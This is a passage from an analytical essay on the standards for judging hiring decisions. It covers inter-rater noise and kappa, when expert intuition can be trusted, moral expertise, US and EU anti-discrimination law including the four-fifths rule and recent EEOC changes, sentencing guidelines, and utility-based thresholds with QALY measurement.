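An audit at an insurance company produced similar figures. The median difference was 55 per cent among underwriters, who set premiums, and 43 per cent among claims adjusters, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business. When researchers asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 per cent.

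Judges disagree too. In an experiment reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), judges differed substantially in whether they sent offenders to prison and for how long. In another study, described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

The usual remedy is to average several independent judgements. If all the experts share a bias *b*, and each also makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the average squared error of the mean of *n* ratings is:

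*b*² + σ²/*n*

With the earlier 5-point penalty for group B and random errors of 10 points, the average squared error for that group is 125 with one recruiter, 50 with four and 29 with 25. It cannot fall below 25, however many recruiters the firm uses.

Structured assessment needs fewer resources. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a "reasoned rule", which gives equal weight to perhaps six to eight variables that clearly bear on the outcome. The same file then always gets the same score. They report that in many settings such rules are about as accurate as statistical models fitted to outcomes, and that equal-weight formulas have worked in personnel selection. But someone still has to choose the variables. If the whole panel thinks it obvious that an unbroken employment record matters, the rule will consistently penalise everyone who took time off to raise children.

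### Cohen's kappa and shared prejudice

For yes-or-no labels, researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Suppose the experts read 100 files, agree on 80, and each call half of the applicants qualified. By chance, both would say "qualified" on a quarter of the files and "unqualified" on another quarter, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

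*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) measured agreement among eight law students, who trained for more than ten rounds until their disagreements no longer came from different readings of the guidelines. Two or three of them then marked each type of feature, such as definitions, obligations and exceptions, in 200 legal provisions. Afterwards they learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and could revise their answers. Agreement usually rose, as these kappa scores show (the study used a three-person version of kappa where three students marked a feature).

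| Feature | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that the law defines | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Text of exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A researcher then corrected labels that misapplied the guidelines. This improves consistency, but it makes the final labels depend on one person's reading of those guidelines. All the scores date from after the training, so they don't show how much it helped.

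*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) compares two studies with different amounts of training. In one, 27 law students had extensive training and then marked which elements of a model of the right to a fair trial applied to the court's legal reasoning. They agreed about 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. In the other, 41 students had less training and predicted from the facts alone whether the court would find a violation. Their kappa was about 0.26 with the legal model and 0.24 without it.

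Mumford and colleagues credit much of the difference to training. This is plausible, but predicting a court's decision is also harder than marking up the reasons it gave. The better-trained students also held discussions after every hour of work, which may account for some of their agreement. Specialist knowledge helped surprisingly little. Students who had studied the human rights convention at university reached 0.60 on the marking task, compared with 0.58 for those who had not.

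Even a high kappa does not show that experts are right, because the formula does not include the correct answers. In the example of the two experts and their 100 files, a shared prejudice against group B might lead both to reject ten qualified people from group B and accept ten unqualified people from group A instead. The totals would stay the same, and so would kappa. Prejudice could also make the experts agree more often. If ten of the 20 files on which they disagreed came from group B, and each expert had accepted five of those, they would agree on ten more files if both now rejected all ten.

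| | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgements | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Prejudice swaps ten qualified people for ten unqualified ones | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Prejudice settles the doubtful files from group B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the experts agree on 90 files and each accepts 45 people, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.395 / 0.495, or about 0.80. Their prejudice has raised their agreement from "moderate" to the top of "substantial". An arbiter who looks only at the files on which they disagree would miss the errors they share. Hiding names and photographs from the panel may weaken the prejudice, although a college or a postcode can still reveal a person's group.

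### When experience produces skill

Agreement among experts cannot establish that they are right, so it makes sense to look at how they acquired their skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals use it well. They expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition, but after working on the question together for several years, they found that they mostly agreed.

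Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting expert judgement. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses appear to meet both conditions, since infections have early signs and a blood test soon confirms or refutes a suspicion. Stock pickers do not meet the first, because any public information that could predict a share's price should already have affected it.

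Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Recruiters are poorly placed to learn from their decisions. They may wait months to find out how a new employee is doing, and a recruiter who wrongly rejects applicants from group B as weak will rarely see evidence of the mistake. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein cite, listed personnel selectors and court judges among professionals who performed poorly despite their experience. Livestock judges and test pilots were among those who did well. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of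 their tasks but not at others. A firm therefore needs to check whether its experts are good at the specific judgement it needs.

Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to the accuracy of their judgements. When Kahneman was in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident in them afterwards.

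A firm can partly repair these conditions. It could ask its assessors to make specific predictions, such as whether a recruit will pass the probation period, and tell them the results. It could also interview them about particular cases, as the researchers did with the nurses, and check whether the cues they mention predict anything. But these steps improve only judgements that a later event can confirm, as a blood test can confirm that a nurse was right about an infection. No test result or sales figure can show how much credit an applicant deserves for having overcome obstacles, or whether qualified people from both groups ought to have the same chance. To settle these questions, experts would need expertise in ethics as well as hiring.

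### Are there moral experts?

Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that there can be experts in ethics. Moral philosophers know the relevant concepts, have practice in spotting bad arguments, and can think full-time about what is right. Someone with these advantages and a good knowledge of the facts should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without them. Singer's argument depends only on people often going wrong in ethics through ignorance or muddled reasoning, and on some people being less prone to this than others, so it doesn't require a special faculty for seeing moral truths.

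The main difficulty is how non-experts could identify moral experts. Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). A layperson who knows no meteorology can still check a forecaster's record against the weather. To check a moral adviser's record in the same way, the layperson would already need to know the right moral answers, and would then have less need of an adviser. Professional reputation is a poor substitute because highly regarded moral philosophers defend incompatible theories. A firm could get almost any answer it liked by choosing which philosopher to consult.

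A defender of moral expertise can reply that experts give reasons, which other people can examine. This is a good reply, and it also helps with Alison Hills's worry that someone who takes a moral verdict on trust may be right without understanding why. A recruiter who has to explain a rejection needs that understanding. But if the firm accepts a conclusion because it finds the argument convincing, it is relying on the argument and its own judgement of it. The expert has been a useful teacher but has not supplied a standard that the firm should accept on authority.

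Another reply is that researchers can test moral judgement indirectly, much as a noise audit can expose unreliable judgements without using any right answers. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral puzzles, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one puzzle, participants judged whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In another, they judged whether someone may push a person in front of the trolley to save the five. The order should not affect what is right in either case, but it affected participants' answers, about as much for philosophers as for everyone else. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

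Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but the order effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues being tested.

These experiments don't refute Singer. They used a few hard puzzles, and a philosopher might do no better than anyone else on a questionnaire but still do better over a month of reading and argument. Stable answers wouldn't have proved expertise either, since a person can be consistently wrong. The results are more troubling for anyone who wants moral experts to label data, because giving quick verdicts on one case after another is much more like answering a questionnaire than spending a month on reading and argument.

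A firm could shuffle the files for each expert and average the answers, so no single order dominates. But if people judge a case more harshly in one order than in the other, the average falls between the two judgements, and there is no particular reason to think the right answer lies there.

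## Can legal rules supply the missing standard?

A firm that uses legal rules as its standard does not have to decide whose moral judgement to trust. A legislature with recognised authority enacts and publishes the norm, regulators and courts enforce it, and anyone who thinks a court has misapplied it can appeal. If a panel of experts underrates an applicant from group B, she can only ask the firm to reconsider, but she can sue if the firm breaks the law.

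Legal authority does not make a norm right. Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, no general federal statute prohibited private American employers from refusing to hire people because of their race. Anti-discrimination law also covers only some of the mistakes a firm might want to correct. For example, the six qualified people in group A whom the recruiters missed, perhaps because a reader was tired, have no claim under it.

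### Discrimination by treatment and by effect

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. (From here on, A and B are assumed to be ethnic groups.) Title VII covers two forms of discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). In disparate treatment, the employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent. It arises when a practice that looks neutral, such as a test that everyone takes, disadvantages one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it.

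The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required either a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the company still lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court mentioned an earlier case in which 58 per cent of white people and 6 per cent of Black people had passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's.

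Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the lawyers in the Justice Department who advise the executive branch:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the job and is "consistent with business necessity".
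3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

European Union law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. These categories only roughly match those in American law. For example, direct discrimination does not require a hostile motive, and the words "would put" allow a claim of indirect discrimination even where nobody has statistics on the harm.

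In the hiring example, the two American doctrines lead to different figures. The best evidence of disparate treatment is that the recruiters picked 90 per cent of qualified applicants in group A and 70 per cent in group B. For disparate impact, a court would normally start with all applicants and compare the selection rates, which were 58 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B.

### The four-fifths rule

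The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal bodies, contain a rule of thumb for the second comparison. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The recruiters' ratio is 34/58, or 0.59, well below the 0.8 threshold.

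Treating qualified applicants equally would not raise the ratio to 0.8. Suppose the recruiters shortlisted 90 per cent of the qualified people in each group and changed nothing else. They would pick 36 qualified people from group B and the same six unqualified ones, and the ratio would rise to 42/58, or 0.72. A shortlist that matched the audit perfectly would have a lower ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. To pass while keeping 58 people from group A, the firm would need 47 from group B, at least seven of them unqualified according to the audit.

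This does not make the perfect shortlist unlawful, because the rule is a guideline for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. Under the EEOC's text, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. If a firm selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,500 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. The text also says that a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If the firm had advertised widely among people in group B with little experience, that might explain why fewer of them were qualified.

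The agencies' policy also differs from what courts enforce. Under the guidelines, agencies usually take no action over one part of a hiring process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates overall, but its written test screened out Black candidates disproportionately. The Supreme Court allowed the Black candidates who failed the test to sue.

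Software developers have often overlooked these qualifications. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that researchers took one part of disparate-impact law, turned it into a "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. A program using this metric would reject the perfect shortlist because 0.67 is less than 0.8. A court would then consider whether the audit's standard is related to the job. The firm could lose, as Duke Power did, if "qualified" depends on a diploma that the work does not require, but it has a good defence if "qualified" depends on skills that the work uses every day.

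### Limits on the remedy

Anti-discrimination law also restricts how a firm may correct a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, set promotion exams for firefighters, and minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, and that a large statistical gap was not enough.

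Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race. A developer who discovered that the formula had copied the recruiters' 5-point penalty for group B might want to add 5 points to every score from that group. Statistically, this would only cancel an error, but it looks a lot like what the statute forbids, if a court considers the formula an employment test. Fitting a new formula to ratings from people who cannot see an applicant's group would probably be easier to defend.

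### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why general rules leave some cases undecided. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but less clearly to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". He thought it unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they would want in the cases they missed. Lawmakers who never considered toy cars, for example, have not decided whether a quiet park matters more than a child's pleasure.

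Hart still considered rules useful, since most cases are as clear as the ordinary car. His critic Lon Fuller thought even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it would be odd to read the rule as forbidding the memorial. A developer who encodes the dictionary meaning of "vehicle" would therefore get some apparently easy cases wrong as well.

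In employment law, the phrase "business necessity" is at least as open to interpretation as "vehicle", because Title VII does not define it. Interpretations of the phrase and its European counterpart place very different burdens on a firm whose high-school diploma requirement excludes more people in group B.

| Source | What the firm would have to show |
|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Evidence from a formal study that the requirement is valid for this job |
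| Office of Legal Counsel | A reasonable link to a valid business purpose, with a presumption that the diploma is job-related |
| EU directive | That the requirement is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |

A firm that follows the guidelines can, for example, collect data on whether people with diplomas perform better. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study. It also reads "necessary" as a word that can mean merely convenient or helpful. Two lawyers labelling the same rejections as lawful or unlawful could therefore disagree about nearly all the doubtful ones, even if both had read the file correctly.

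### Rules and standards

Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by writing a rule instead of a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it means for a particular driver. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they are most worthwhile when similar situations arise often. Software that screens thousands of applications seems an ideal case for rules.

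But a precise rule fits some cases badly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the firm interviews four of the men and three of the women. The women's interview rate is 0.75 times the men's, which fails the four-fifths test, although interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal.

A precise rule is also easy to game. In the hiring example, once the recruiters have 42 people from group B, they can meet the four-fifths threshold by cutting the list for group A from 58 to 52. They would have to drop two qualified people as well as the four unqualified ones. This would raise the ratio to 0.81 without adding anyone from group B.

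European courts have mostly preferred a standard. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The Court thought that this gap did not, on the face of it, show that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women qualified. But it said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The Court did not define "considerably" or "long" in numbers.

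Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that this vagueness is part of how EU equality law works. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence is good enough, which allows them to respond to new kinds of discrimination. The paper proposes a common statistic for presenting evidence but leaves the verdict to judges. Its argument counts against software that treats one fixed gap as the legal definition of discrimination, but does not rule out software that flags suspicious gaps.

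Laux and Ruschemeier show how this affects someone who supervises a hiring system in Europe. The developer might promise that the system keeps every group's selection rate above 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, which the supervisor could check with simple arithmetic. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the supervisor is not bound by the developer's measure and has to consider EU non-discrimination law. The system can pass the developer's test and still produce shortlists that a court finds discriminatory, or fail the test when a court would find no discrimination.

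### Court decisions as training data

A developer who cannot encode a standard directly might train a model on the decisions of courts that have applied it. But there is no independent way to check whether those decisions are correct. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of one legal procedure can be assessed only through another, such as an appeal. If an appeal court reverses a judgment, its decision becomes the correct answer for legal purposes, though a higher court may reverse that decision too.

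They put the point strongly, and it applies better to some questions than to others. Whether a manager wrote an email is a matter of fact, and a court can get it wrong even if nobody appeals. Some legal philosophers, notably Ronald Dworkin, have argued that hard cases also have right answers that judges can miss. But a developer who accepts Dworkin's view still has no list of those answers. Whether a firm had a good enough reason to require a diploma is a judgement, and the available record contains only what judges decided.

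A model trained on that record is another imitative learner, with judges in place of recruiters, and it inherits whatever biases the judges share. Its sample is also unusual. Parties tend to settle disputes when the result is obvious, so the model may learn more about borderline cases than ordinary ones. Unlike the recruiters' record, judgments usually include published reasons that a reader can check against the statute, but a yes-or-no label discards those reasons.

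### The federal sentencing guidelines

The United States has tried for decades to make judges more consistent by giving them an external norm. Studies like Partridge and Eldridge's, in which judges sentenced the same offenders very differently, added to the pressure for the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act created a commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987 and were binding on federal judges.

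Under the guidelines, a judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and places the defendant in one of six categories according to their criminal record. A table then gives a range in months. At level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone in the worst category. When the guidelines were binding, a judge could leave the range only for reasons that the commission had not adequately taken into account.

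This norm was only partly external, because the commission started from data on about 10,000 past cases and kept to existing practice for many crimes. It deliberately raised sentences for some others. Where it followed past practice, the table resembled a formula fitted to a recruiter's ratings. It could remove differences between individual judges, but not a bias that most of them shared.

The differences between judges did shrink. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated how far apart two typical judges' average sentences would be if the judges had comparable cases. The gap fell from 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, just before the guidelines to 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. However, two judges' averages may match even though they disagree about every defendant, for example if one is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs and the other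 is the opposite.

The guidelines also preserved one of the best-known disparities in American sentencing. In 1986, Congress had set the same five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. The commission extended this 100-to-1 ratio throughout its drug table. In 2000, more than 80 per cent of federal crack defendants were Black. Judges who applied the table without error would have sentenced consistently and still produced the disparity.

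In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. It held that the binding system was unconstitutional because it let judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they may depart from it if they give reasons. Much like people who use a decision-support system, they receive a recommendation but are responsible for the result.

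The economist and lawyer Crystal Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges and found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) that differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. Researchers disagree about the ruling's effect on racial disparities. Yang estimated in *Free at Last?* (2015) that the gap in sentences between Black and white defendants grew by almost two months, or about 4 per cent of the average sentence. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed cases from arrest and looked for a sudden change at the time of the ruling. They found no evidence that *Booker* had increased the gap.

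Disparity can also arise before a judge consults the sentencing table. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Starr and Rehavi, 2014) found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of this difference, especially charges that carry a minimum sentence. A perfectly consistent sentencing table would pass this disparity on, because the charge is one of its inputs.

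But the extra freedom also let judges correct the norm itself. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could give a shorter sentence because they disagreed with the 100-to-1 ratio. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 three years later. So some of the new inconsistency between judges arose because some rejected a rule that Congress would soon abandon.

### When the law changes

American policy on disparate impact has changed quickly since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability. The EEOC then decided to close almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to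 an internal memo described in *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025). It was expected to send complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own.

In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, which pressures employers to make decisions by race. It said disparate impact should be used only to detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. The Justice Department told businesses that using aptitude tests and criminal-background checks would not violate Title VII merely because the results differ between groups.

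The worry about pressure on employers is reasonable, and New Haven's decision to discard its exam results is an example. The opinion's reading of Title VII is harder to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of discriminatory intent in that case, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The opinion's presumption that hiring requirements are job-related is also awkward, because Congress put the burden of proving this on the employer in 1991. Still, the Supreme Court read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), and it may do the same for Title VII.

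Critics have attacked both documents. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights accuses the president of misunderstanding the law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. Employers have reason to be careful, because the opinion states the executive branch's position and does not bind the courts, Title VII has not changed, and rejected applicants can still sue.

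The guidelines may soon disappear. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw their interpretive parts, which probably include the four-fifths rule and the instructions for validating a test. The EEOC plans for the rule to take effect in January 2027 (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). Employers would then lose a recognised way to defend their tests but would keep the legal risk (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

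Later that month, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. That guidance had advised employers to weigh the seriousness of an offence, the time since it happened and the nature of the job, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026). A developer could have built those three factors into a screening program as a reasonable reading of federal policy, and the program would still apply them now that the EEOC has rescinded the guidance.

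A separate proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. If it succeeds and a firm stops keeping these records, the firm will struggle to calculate the ratio of 0.59. But the same figures can also matter for claims of intentional discrimination, on which the EEOC now concentrates, because an unexplained gap between equally qualified applicants is evidence of disparate treatment with or without the four-fifths rule.

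In Europe, the AI Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. But Laux and Ruschemeier note that it contains no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and they doubt that the technical standards meant to add detail will settle all the difficult questions. A developer who wants to know what counts as discrimination therefore has to consult the equality directives and the case law.

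The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The equality directives remain in force during the delay, so until December 2027 a European employer can be liable for a discriminatory shortlist even though the developer of its software had no duty under Article 10 to look for the bias.

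## Can a stated utility function supply the missing standard?

Anti-discrimination law largely leaves a firm free to decide how many unqualified people it will interview to avoid missing a qualified one. Decision theorists use a utility function to answer such questions. Coherence alone permits almost any utility function, so the firm has to choose the numbers itself, but it can then use them to score every shortlist.

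### From values to a threshold

Suppose that shortlisting a qualified applicant gains the firm *b* units, shortlisting an unqualified one costs it *c* units, and rejecting anyone counts as zero. If an applicant has a probability *p* of being qualified, the expected utility of shortlisting her is:

EU(shortlist) = *p* · *b* − (1 − *p*) · *c*

The firm should shortlist her if this is more than zero, which happens when:

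*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a wasted interview uses 1 unit of staff time and a qualified candidate is worth 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2. Among applicants exactly at the threshold, the firm would interview four unqualified people for each qualified one, and the gain from the qualified one would equal the staff time lost on the other four. Only the ratio of *b* to *c* affects the threshold, so values of 400 and 100 would lead to the same decisions.

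The recruiters shortlisted 82 qualified people and ten unqualified ones, for a score of 82 × 4 − 10 × 1 = 318. If they had picked 90 per cent of the qualified people in group B, as they did in group A, they would have shortlisted 36 instead of 28, and the score would have been 32 units higher, at 350.

Writing the values down also helps people see what they disagree about. Suppose two managers disagree about whether to interview an applicant. They may differ on her chance of being qualified, which a skills test could help settle. Or they may both put it at 50 per cent, but one thinks a qualified candidate is worth four wasted interviews while the other thinks a wasted interview is four times as bad as a missed candidate. The second manager's threshold is 0.8, and a skills test won't change it. Some improvements don't depend on the exact values. For example, adding eight qualified people from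 group B raises the score for any positive *b*.

### Whose values, and who gains

The firm's figure of 4 reflects its own interests. An interview may matter far more to a qualified applicant who has been out of work for a year than it does to the firm. If *b* included her interests and rose to 9, the threshold would fall to 0.1 and the firm would have to interview many more people. Expected utility theory contains no rule for whose interests count or whether managers, applicants or the wider public should decide.

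Adding up units also ignores who receives them, as the scores of some possible shortlists show.

| Shortlist | Qualified people | Unqualified people | Score | Gap between the groups' rates for qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiters' choices | 82 | 10 | 318 | 20 points |
| Plus six qualified people from group A | 88 | 10 | 342 | 30 points |
| Plus six qualified people from group B | 88 | 10 | 342 | 5 points |

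A firm that cares about the gap can include it in the utility function, for example by subtracting one unit for each percentage point. The third shortlist then scores 337 and the second 312. But the firm also has to choose the size of the penalty. At more than 2.4 units per point, interviewing six additional qualified people from group A lowers the shortlist's score, even though nobody in group B loses anything. People would disagree about whether that result is absurd.

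### Measuring what people value

Health economists have long put numbers on outcomes that have no price. They often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Researchers find the weights in between by asking people to make hypothetical choices.

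Two common methods are the standard gamble and the time trade-off, and *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives a simple example of each. In a standard gamble, people choose between staying in poor health for certain and taking a gamble that brings either full health or death. If someone finds the two options equally attractive when the chance of full health is 0.8, the poor health state has a weight of 0.8. In a time trade-off, people say how much life they would give up to avoid a health problem. If ten years with frequent headaches seem as good as seven years without them, the weight is 7/10, or 0.7.

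The methods should give the same weight for the same state, but they don't. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, asked students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The standard gamble produced higher weights for all three states they tested. They then adjusted each student's answers for three well-known habits:

- Loss aversion, in which people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. It raises the weights from both methods.
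- Probability weighting, in which people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. It affects only the standard gamble.
- Valuing some years of life more than others, which affects only the time trade-off.

| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, adjusted | Standard gamble, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight trouble with walking and usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
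| Moderate trouble with walking, slight trouble with usual activities, slight pain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Severe pain, moderate trouble with walking and usual activities, slight trouble with self-care | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The unadjusted differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose a health service can either give someone in the worst of these states ten more years of life in that state, or cure someone else of it for ten years. With the time trade-off weight, the cure is worth more (6.1 QALYs, against 3.9 for the extra years). With the standard gamble weight, the extra years are worth more (5.2 QALYs, against 4.8 for the cure).

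The adjustment for loss aversion depends on which starting point the theory assumes. Lipman and colleagues found that the typical student gave losses twice the weight of gains. If such a person accepts a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health and weighs probabilities accurately, the adjusted weight is 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.67, instead of 0.8. This formula assumes that people treat the poor health state as their starting point and death as a loss from there. Someone who treats full health as the starting point would need a different formula.

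After the adjustments, the two methods no longer differed significantly. This is encouraging, but both methods could still be wrong. The adjusted weight of 0.49 for slight trouble with walking and usual activities implies that a year in this state is worth less than half a healthy year, whereas the official Dutch value is 0.876. The students' youth and good health may explain some of the difference, and Lipman and colleagues want further checks. The gap between the methods remained when they used standard mathematical formulas for the adjustments instead of each person's measured curve. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, have since extended the approach to 150 members of the public.

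It is also unclear whether loss aversion is a mistake. Someone who hates losses may be miscalculating, or may care more about losing what they have. Lipman and colleagues take no position on this. A health service that uses adjusted weights has to take one, because it removes loss aversion from the preferences people reported to the researchers.

People's answers also depend on whether they choose between options or price them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described such preference reversals in 1971. Offered an almost certain $4 or a roughly 30 per cent chance of $16, many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one. A utility function cannot rank each bet above the other, so a researcher who wants one has to decide whether to believe the choices or the prices.

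A firm could run into the same problem when it sets *b* and *c*. A manager might say she would accept four wasted interviews to find one more qualified person, which implies a threshold of 0.2. If the firm then asked what chance of being qualified an applicant would need before she would want to meet him, she might say 50 per cent, which implies that a qualified candidate is worth only one wasted interview. The firm could show her the conflict and ask her to think again. Her new answer would probably be better considered, but she may not have had an exact number in mind to begin with.

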